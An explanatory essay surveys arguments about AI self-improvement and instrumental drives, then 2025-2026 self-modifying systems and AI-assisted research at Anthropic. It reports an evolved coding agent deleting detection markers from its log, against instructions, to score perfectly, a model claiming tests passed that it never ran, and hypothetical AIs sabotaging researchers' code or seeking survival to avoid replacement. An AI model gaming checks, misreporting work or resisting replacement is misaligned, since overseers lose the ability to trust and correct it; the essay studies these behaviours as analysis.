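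Yudkowsky's seed AI was to have an understanding of its own code built in from the beginning. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares describe modern AIs as grown and not crafted, since engineers understand the training process but not the network it produces. They still expect AIs to improve themselves. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the book's website, concludes that "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will", and suggests that they may become clever enough to understand and edit "their own mess of weights", or may work out how to build a much more comprehensible AI.

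Both routes the page describes lead back to a program that the machine can read, though it leaves room for some other route. On these two routes, the AI doesn't start with a readable program and has to achieve one later. Until then, it is capable but can't yet improve itself safely. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively …* says that the book's own story about an AI called Sable includes such a period, since Sable becomes dangerous before it has worked out how to align itself. If so, Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Salib that safe self-improvement is difficult, but disagree with him about how much safety that difficulty brings.

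### Would it improve itself anyway?

Salib's argument is about risk, so its force depends on the odds. Suppose a chess machine earns 0.50 points a game. It can train a successor that would earn 0.60 if it also had the goal of winning, and only 0.05 if training gave it some other goal. If p is the probability that the goal survives, the successor's expected score is

0.60 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p)

This is more than 0.50 only if p is above about 0.82. A machine that could read the successor's scoring rule might easily assign p a value that high, but one that couldn't would probably stay as it was. The threshold falls as the benefit grows, so if the successor would earn 0.90 with the right goal, p needs to be above only about 0.53.

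The threshold for p falls much further if the machine can't keep its present position. Suppose its owners are about to replace it with a model that will average 0.10 points a game. Then training a successor of its own is worth the risk whenever p is above about 0.09. Salib notes that people are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones. He thinks this would give AIs a reason to obstruct human research, for example by adding bugs to the researchers' code. It could also give them a reason to risk training their own successors.

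An AI could also become more effective without training anything. It could run exact copies of itself, which would start with the same goals. Salib answers that a goal may refer to the AI that holds it, as in "maximise the metal that I bend", and a copy with that goal would be a competitor. He adds that large groups often behave in ways none of their members intended. The AI could instead run on faster hardware, which he accepts is fairly low-risk. But it might have to do something as conspicuous as building a chip factory, and running much faster could give it new priorities.

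These replies are weaker than his argument about training. Many goals don't refer to the agent that has them, and an AI can rent more computers without building a factory. It could also work on its scaffold, the code around a language model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. People write scaffolds in normal programming languages, so an AI might be able to read and repair one without understanding its own weights. Changing its prompts could affect what it pursues, since they contain instructions, but fixing a faulty search tool probably wouldn't.

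An opaque program therefore weakens the case that an AI will redesign its own mind, but it weakens the case that the AI will seek speed, copies and better tools much less. Bostrom never thought that every agent would want to be more intelligent, since thinking takes time and energy, and an agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. He expects an agent to value cognitive enhancement very highly in at least one special case, when it has nearly unlimited goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

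Salib also predicts that whether AIs would hold back depends on the order in which they acquire three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor with their goals. An AI that acquired the first ability before the second would improve itself until it recognised the risk, and one that could already align its successors would have no reason to stop.

Salib thinks AIs will most likely become able to recognise the risk first, then to improve themselves, and then to align the improved systems. To recognise the risk, an AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might not share them. To improve itself, it would have to know this and also be an expert in machine learning. Alignment is harder than either, because there are probably many more ways to build a capable system than one that is both capable and aligned. The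 same order holds among people, most of whom can follow the argument about risk, while a few can advance the state of the art and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

The ranking is plausible for an agent that learns about itself as a person does. A network could instead become very good at machine learning research through practice, without ever considering its own goals. Salib excludes such systems because they are not self-improving in his sense, though he calls attempts to build them a serious danger.

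AIs may also have little choice about whether to improve themselves. The same LessWrong comment argues that once AIs can do the work of self-improvement, their makers will have them do it, and that this has in some ways already started. Salib recognises that people might go ahead with improving AI on their own. He hopes that AIs could cooperate to prevent this, partly because they might be able to prove their intentions by showing one another their code. But he admits in a footnote that this works only if the other AI can understand the relevant code. The opacity that makes each AI cautious about self-improvement would therefore also make it harder for AIs to agree to hold back.

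### Three ways to value the future

An AI that can't read its program might still try to keep its goals. Everitt and colleagues, who include Hutter, found that whether it tries depends on how it evaluates its own future. They imagine a chess-playing AI that types its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives the maximum score whatever happens. They define three kinds of agent:

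- A **hedonistic agent** scores each future event with the utility function it will have at the time.
- An **ignorant agent** scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts that it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it changes.
- A **realistic agent** also uses its present utility function, and predicts what its modified self would choose.

Suppose the AI has 100 games left and now earns 0.50 points a game. After typing the command it would have no reason to play well, and would earn 0.05. These are the totals that each agent would expect (the numbers are invented):

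| Agent | Keep the utility function | Type the command | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 50 | 100 | Types it |
| Ignorant | 50 | 50 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 50 | 5 | Doesn't type it |

Everitt and colleagues proved that the hedonistic agent can always choose optimally by giving itself the maximum score. The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it might ruin itself by accident. A realistic agent that begins by choosing optimally will make only harmless changes to itself, since every later version will choose equally well by the original utility function. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent would keep its utility function if it modified itself only for a strict gain. The 2016 result by Everitt and colleagues covers agents that break ties in any way.

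Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", because such agents are defined as judging the future in the right way. Their paper's main contribution is to show which agents Omohundro was talking about. His AI predicts the consequences of a change and judges them by its present goals, so it is a realistic agent. Everitt and colleagues warn that designers who build agents to maximise reward at every step could produce hedonistic ones. Even a realistic agent might tamper with the chess program to make it report wins, since the theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the information that goes into it.

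None of this mentions readable code, which supports the view that goal preservation doesn't need it. But the agents in these models always know exactly what each modification will do. Everitt and colleagues name this as the next assumption to relax, and an opaque program makes it doubtful. A realistic agent that misjudges its rewrites could end up no better off than an ignorant one, even though it has good reason to protect its goals.

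### How mistakes build up

Tětek and colleagues calculated how badly things could go for an agent that isn't perfectly rational. One of their agents sometimes picks an action that is worse than the best one by up to a small amount, ε. If it can modify itself, its possible loss after t steps grows in proportion to

ε ÷ γ^(t − 1)

until there is nothing left to lose. Here γ is the discount factor, which measures how much the agent values a point at the next step compared with a point now. If γ is 0.99, the most it can ever look forward to is 100 points, and a point 500 steps away is worth 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066 points today. A mistake that costs 0.01 points in today's terms could therefore be a rewrite that will cost about 1.5 points when the time comes. After about 920 steps the possible loss reaches the full 100.

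Other faults don't build up in this way. If the agent always makes the choice it judges best, but its beliefs about the world or its utility function are slightly wrong, its possible loss stays the same however long it runs. This is because it never chooses a modification it judges to be worse, and its judgments are nearly right.

An opaque AI's mistakes about itself seem closer to the first kind. In the model, the agent may be wrong about its environment but not about how a rewrite changes its behaviour. If an opaque AI installs a rewrite that doesn't do what it expected, that looks like picking the wrong action, the fault that can grow. The formula gives the worst case for an agent that can change anything at any time. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly.

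### Goals that an AI cannot state

Philosophers have also questioned whether a rational agent has to preserve its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent can abandon a goal without violating instrumental rationality. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. Once the agent abandons a goal, it no longer has that goal, so it never has the goal and fails to act on it at the same time.

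The 2025 argument may be correct about what rationality requires, but Omohundro needed only a prediction about behaviour. An agent that is considering dropping a goal still has that goal. If it chooses the option that best serves its present goals, it will normally keep the goal, whether or not dropping it would be irrational. The 2025 argument is stronger against the view that every intelligent agent will choose this way simply because it is intelligent.

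Bostrom observes that people often seem content to let their deepest values drift, and suggests this may be because they don't know precisely what their values are. An AI with opaque goals would be in a similar position. Omohundro expected an AI to make backup copies of its utility function, but it could hardly do so if it had never written one down.

Writing down a utility function might even be a mistake for an AI. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, point out that an agent that maximises a utility function will sacrifice anything the function leaves out for the smallest gain in what it includes. An AI that described its values incompletely could permanently lose the values it left out. They conclude that it might decide against becoming a utility maximiser, especially if it had only a limited understanding of itself.

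Becoming perfectly consistent may also bring little benefit. Omohundro's driver wastes fuel going round in circles, but Armstrong and colleagues note that real people are sometimes talked into buying an extended warranty and don't keep losing money in the same way. An AI that was equally good at limiting its losses would have little reason to become perfectly consistent. The pressure to do so would be much greater if competitors were looking for weaknesses to exploit. Of all the steps in Omohundro's argument, the one in which the AI replaces its goals with an explicit utility function is probably weakened most when the program is opaque.

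### Survival and resources

Self-protection requires far less self-knowledge than rewriting one's own code. A chess network doesn't need to know how its weights produce its moves to predict that it will win no games after someone switches it off.

Opacity could even strengthen the motive for self-preservation. A machine that could write its goals into a successor could let the successor pursue them without it. Bostrom remarks that survival as a particular program may not matter much to software agents, because they can make exact duplicates. An opaque network can also copy itself without understanding itself, so it doesn't depend entirely on one computer. But if it doesn't trust any other design to share its goals, it has more reason to make sure that it or a copy survives.

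Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, give a mathematical version of the argument about resources. They divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step, an agent decides how to split its resources among the regions and what to do in each, and its actions may use up resources or produce more. It picks the feasible plan with the highest utility, which is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states.

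An agent may have reason to use a region even if it is indifferent to it, meaning that its utility is the same whatever state the region is in. Suppose a chess machine cares only about its data centre and is indifferent to a nearby field. It has 10 units of electricity, and its plan for the data centre uses 8. It could use the other 2 to cover the field with solar panels, which would generate enough electricity to replace those 2 units and then keep producing more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan like this, which gives back the resources it uses, a cheap lunch. They prove that adding one to an existing plan never lowers the agent's utility if it uses only spare resources in a region the agent is indifferent to. If the extra electricity would help the machine win more games, covering the field is strictly better.

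In the model, the agent also trades with others only while trade brings it more than taking what they have. The model does not represent the agent's program, and none of the agent's actions rewrites anything. The proof therefore shows that this part of the drives argument does not require self-modification, whether or not the program is readable. However, the proof assumes that the agent can find the best of all feasible plans, which no real system can do.

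In practice, whether an agent gathers resources depends more on its circumstances than on its design. Bostrom writes that doing so may not be worth the effort for an agent without advanced technology, or for one whose equally powerful rivals have already taken everything within reach. If an agent can get resources easily, he thinks even a modest goal could be enough to make it gather them. An AI whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips might finish them and then use any spare resources to count them again, since each check would make it slightly more certain of the number.

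### A warning or a prediction

Armstrong and colleagues separate two claims in Omohundro's paper. The weaker claim, which they consider nearly certain, is that an AI of ordinary design could develop the drives. Omohundro shows how an AI could reach each stage while only pursuing a simple goal. The stronger claim, that AIs very probably would develop the drives, needs assumptions that Omohundro doesn't defend. Armstrong and colleagues judge the paper to be much better as a warning about what could happen than as a statement of what must happen.

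Armstrong and colleagues test the drives argument against human beings. People are intelligent and have goals, but many turn down powerful careers, and few work hard at becoming more rational. So either advanced AIs will have different motives from a large part of humanity, or those people would also develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Armstrong and colleagues find both possibilities plausible, but see no real evidence for either in Omohundro's paper. They also suspect that general claims about utility maximisers hold mainly for agents with fairly simple goals.

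This judgement doesn't depend on whether an AI can read its program, but opacity widens the gap between the two claims. An opaque AI could still come to redesign itself and fix its goals in place, perhaps after solving interpretability, but it is much less clear that it would, because it might reasonably decide that the risk was too great. The predictions about survival and resources hold up better, since they depend more on an AI understanding its situation than on it understanding itself.

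Armstrong and colleagues also suggest treating Omohundro's AI as economists treat supply and demand curves, which are useful even though no real market follows them exactly. Designers could then explain how and why their own system would differ from the model, and whether the differences made it safer. They could point to the parts responsible if the code were readable, but with a neural network they may have to rely mostly on how it behaves in tests.

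## What self-modifying systems of 2025 and 2026 change

Several AI systems built since 2025 do modify themselves, and most of them have two very different parts. One is a scaffold of ordinary code, which both people and language models can read. The other is a language model, whose weights neither can read in any detail. This table puts the opening section's questions to four of the systems:

| System | What it reads | What it changes | What stays fixed | How it accepts a change |
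|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its scaffold and the logs of its own tests | Its scaffold | The model's weights, the tests and the search procedure | The new version runs and can still edit code |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Its scaffold | Its scaffold | The same | Any version can stay, but the results of its descendants decide how often it gets more |
| SEAL | The text it has to learn | Its weights, by writing its own training data | The training method | Better answers after training |
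| AlphaEvolve | Programs and their scores | Programs that people have chosen | The scoring program | A high score |

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must prove that a change to its code will help before making it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. They argue that, in practice, most changes to an AI system can't be proved helpful in advance. For example, a new testing tool might improve one coding agent and confuse another, depending on how its language model was trained.

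Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a simple scaffold. The scaffold has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing files, which can only replace a whole file at a time. The system then repeats these steps:

1. **Choose a parent** from an archive of working agents. High scorers have a better chance, agents that already have many working offspring have a worse one, and no agent's chance is zero.
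2. **Find something to improve.** The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the test tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. **Write the change.** The parent edits its own code, which produces a child.
4. **Test the child** on 10 programming tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents face another 140 tasks on one of the two benchmarks.
5. **Add the child to the archive** if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

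A simplified version of the rule for choosing parents divides an agent's score by one more than its number of working children. An agent that scores 0.50 and has four working children gets 0.50 ÷ 5 = 0.10. One that scores 0.30 and has none gets 0.30, so the system is three times as likely to choose it.

Many later agents built on a change that gave the editing tool a find-and-replace command. In simplified form, it works like this:

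```
def replace_text(text, old, new):
    if text.count(old) != 1:
        return "Error: no unique match"
    return text.replace(old, new)
```

This command makes a replacement only if there is exactly one match, whereas Lisp's SUBST function replaces every match. The agent also rewrote the tool's English description, which the language model reads when choosing what to do. McCarthy had wanted people to be able to improve the advice taker by telling it something in a sentence, and the agent improves itself in much the same way. But the effect of the sentence depends on the model, so the agent may still need to test whether a change helps, even after reading its whole scaffold.

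After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix faults in real Python projects. On the full Polyglot benchmark, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search. Some drop on the full benchmark is to be expected, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. The SWE-bench score may also be a little too high, because it comes from a subset of tasks that the system also used to select agents.

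Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, the original agent wrote every change, so the agents could get better at the tests but the rewriting could not improve. Scores rose at first and soon levelled off. In the second, the system kept no archive and always edited its latest working version, so one bad change held back everything after it. The full system did better than both controls on both benchmarks. The first control matters more for recursive self-improvement, because it suggests that the improved agents were also better at making improvements.

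The archive helped partly because some useful changes looked bad at first. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their parents.

The improvements were in the agent's code, and they also worked when that code was used with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's result, although its evolution had not included any Polyglot tasks.

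Lenat said EURISKO's attempts to edit its control code failed because its knowledge of programming was poor. The Darwin Gödel Machine has much more of this knowledge, but it comes from the language model, which the system can't change. Zhang and colleagues accept that this limits how far the system can improve, and leave for future work a version that retrains its own model. They also kept the archive and the rule for choosing parents fixed, because evolving those too might take exponentially more computing. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, make the modification procedure editable.

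### An agent that removed the markers

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote a made-up tool call and result as plain text. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

To detect faked tool use, the team had the scaffold write special markers in the log whenever an agent really used a tool. A model that imitated the log would copy the markers too, so a marker in the model's own text showed that the tool use was faked. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2 points on each, the first for faking no tool use and the second for using tools every time it called the model.

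One agent reached an average of 1.67 by detecting fake tool calls and removing them from the text. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two changes in its line of descent. It did this by no longer putting the markers in the log, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model then had no markers to copy, and the checking program found no fakes, although the fault remained.

The trick resembles H59's false claims of credit in EURISKO. Zhang and colleagues had already hidden the checking functions from the agents, and report that agents cheated more often when they could see the functions. Hiding them did not prevent this trick because the functions relied on a log that the agent could change.

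Omohundro expected an AI to protect its measure of success from this kind of tampering. But the Darwin Gödel Machine evaluates agents only by their score. It has no utility function over outcomes in the world, and its design gives agents no reason to protect the measure.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent with higher coding scores will be better at rewriting itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by comparing the score used to select each agent with the best score among its descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the two were only weakly correlated, at 0.285 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.383 on Polyglot, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

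Their own system judges an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. It adds up all the tests that members of the clade have passed and divides by the number they have taken. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Its own tests | Its descendants' tests | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 of 50 | 36 of 100 | 66 of 150, or 44% |
| Agent B | 22 of 50 | 59 of 100 | 81 of 150, or 54% |

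A rule based on an agent's own score would select A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually select B as the next parent. It chooses partly at random, so an agent with few results still has a chance. On the two benchmarks, the clade estimate correlated with the best scores among descendants at 0.778 and 0.626. To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues left out the results most closely tied to the score they were predicting.

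The system also decides separately whether to create a new agent or test an existing one further. It limits the number of agents to the number of tests raised to the power 0.6, or about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800. An agent that fails nine tasks in a row therefore doesn't keep using tests that could go to a better one.

Wang and colleagues compared the Self-Improving Coding Agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. All three started from the same agent, which solved 24 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent, the best agent so far edits the code, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). It reached 30 tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine 32 and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 34. A difference of two tasks could easily be luck. The difference in computing time was clearer, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin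 Gödel Machine used 1,231.

A longer run on all 500 tasks raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the resulting agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark, none of which were among the 500. It solved 40.1%, up from 34.8% for its ancestor. The leading agent designed by people, using the same language model, solved 39.6%, or one task fewer.

Wang and colleagues prove that anyone who knew the exact expected score of a clade's best eventual member could reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions. Like Schmidhuber's target theorem, this score takes into account all the later rewrites that a rewrite makes possible. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, tests are repeatable, every rewrite uses the same amount of resources, and proofs use none. Schmidhuber's machine, by contrast, has only one life, and working on proofs takes time that it could otherwise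 use to earn rewards.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates the expected score from past tests. In this respect it is closer to Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, which also evaluated a change by what followed it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses neither the proof nor the formal self-description of the 2003 design, and it again leaves the language model unchanged.

### Changing the weights

A system can also change its weights without being able to read them. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model called SEAL writes its own training material. To learn a passage stating that a lighthouse opened in 1850 and closed in 1920, it might write "The lighthouse operated for 70 years" and other consequences of the passage. An ordinary training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to fit these sentences. Afterwards, the model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

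If a set of sentences leads to better answers, further training makes the model more likely to write similar ones. SEAL therefore learns to write better training material for itself, which is a limited form of recursion. It answered 47.0% of questions about short passages correctly, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passages themselves. Its sentences also worked better than those written by GPT-4.1, a stronger model from OpenAI.

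*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a "self-edit" could in principle be any program that changes the system, including its scaffold. SEAL can only choose the training data and a few settings, such as how large the adjustments should be. A fixed procedure written by people turns these choices into new weights. The model learns which choices help, but not how they change its weights.

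This counts as self-modification in the broad sense that Everitt and colleagues use, and it fits the argument that an AI doesn't need a readable program to improve itself. But SEAL includes no method for detecting what else the training has changed. Salib thought an AI with its own goals would hesitate to improve itself for this reason. SEAL provides no evidence about whether he was right, because its designers run the training regardless of any preferences the model might have.

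AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, modifies programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how a person first supplies instructions, an example program and an evaluator that scores new versions. Language models then suggest changes to the code. The system runs each new version through the evaluator and saves the best correct ones as starting points for further changes.

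*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's uses. Matrix multiplication matters for self-improvement because multiplying these tables of numbers takes up much of a neural network's running time. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up the training of Gemini, the family of language models that suggests AlphaEvolve's changes.

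This creates a loose feedback loop. A faster multiplication routine gives the same answers, so AlphaEvolve could improve the training of its own models without any analysis of what their weights meant. In Yudkowsky's scheme this would belong to the first epoch, in which an AI can only make its code do the same thing faster. Faster training may still lead to a better model, but people have to decide to train one and to use it in AlphaEvolve.

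### Models that help to build their successors

AI companies now use their models for much more of the work of building the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, is the most detailed public account of this, though nearly all its figures about the company's own work are self-reported. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system designing and developing its successor entirely by itself, and writes that this hasn't happened. This definition is close to Good's idea, and an AI could meet it without reading or editing its own program.

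Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

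Anthropic regularly runs a test that is close to the old idea of a program improving programs. It gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing a set of checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so Anthropic warns against treating it as a speed-up of real training.

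The evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

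Claude agents have also run a whole project on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

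In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no person involved, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at this level on 26% of the research in August. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the research, and none of it reached AL5. Mint puts the AL4 share at under 1% in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts it at 1% in March.

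About 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time that month. A monitoring system checked their actions in advance and blocked about one in 47,000 of their more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in the month. Unlike the machine in the early writings, which approved its own changes, these agents work under outside checks that they don't control.

Outsiders have had limited success in testing such claims. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the report's staff survey was little evidence of the overall level of risk, because the sample was small and earlier METR research had found that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

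METR later spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic with access to unpublished information. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, which cites the Associated Press. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. However, its index used tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the public version, so readers can verify less of the study than usual.

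The estimates of eight, four and 1.9 measure different things. The last is probably closest to what Good and Yudkowsky had in mind, which was the rate at which the machines improve. This rate naturally rises less than the amount of code. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job takes 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, making it only about 3.6 times as fast. Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

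This kind of acceleration shares one important feature with recursive self-improvement, since better models help produce better models. But each gain could still make the next one larger or smaller. According to METR, the models still worked mainly as assistants, and progress did not yet depend on work they did entirely on their own.

### Whether a model can read itself

Claude can work on the code that trains its successor because people wrote that code for other people to read. A model would also need to understand what its weights do before it could redesign its own mind in the way Yudkowsky imagined.

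Researchers can trace some of a network's calculations from the outside. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two. When the team asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The network had not used that method, so a model that planned changes to itself from such an explanation would be relying on a false description of how it works.

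Models do better at describing how training has changed their behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in January 2025 that they had trained models on examples of risky choices, none of them described as risky. The models then described themselves as inclined to take risks. They could describe some of the effect of a change to their weights, but only after the change had been made.

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested more directly whether models can detect their own internal states. He recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produced in a model, added that pattern while the model was working on something unrelated, and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. In results from October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. In some cases it reported the thought before writing anything related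 to the concept, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own output.

Lindsey's result resembles an unreliable version of the first step Yudkowsky described for his imaginary AI, Aisa, which was to register what it was doing. A model can recognise an added concept without being able to identify which weights produce it, or predict what would happen if one of them changed from 0.31 to 0.29.
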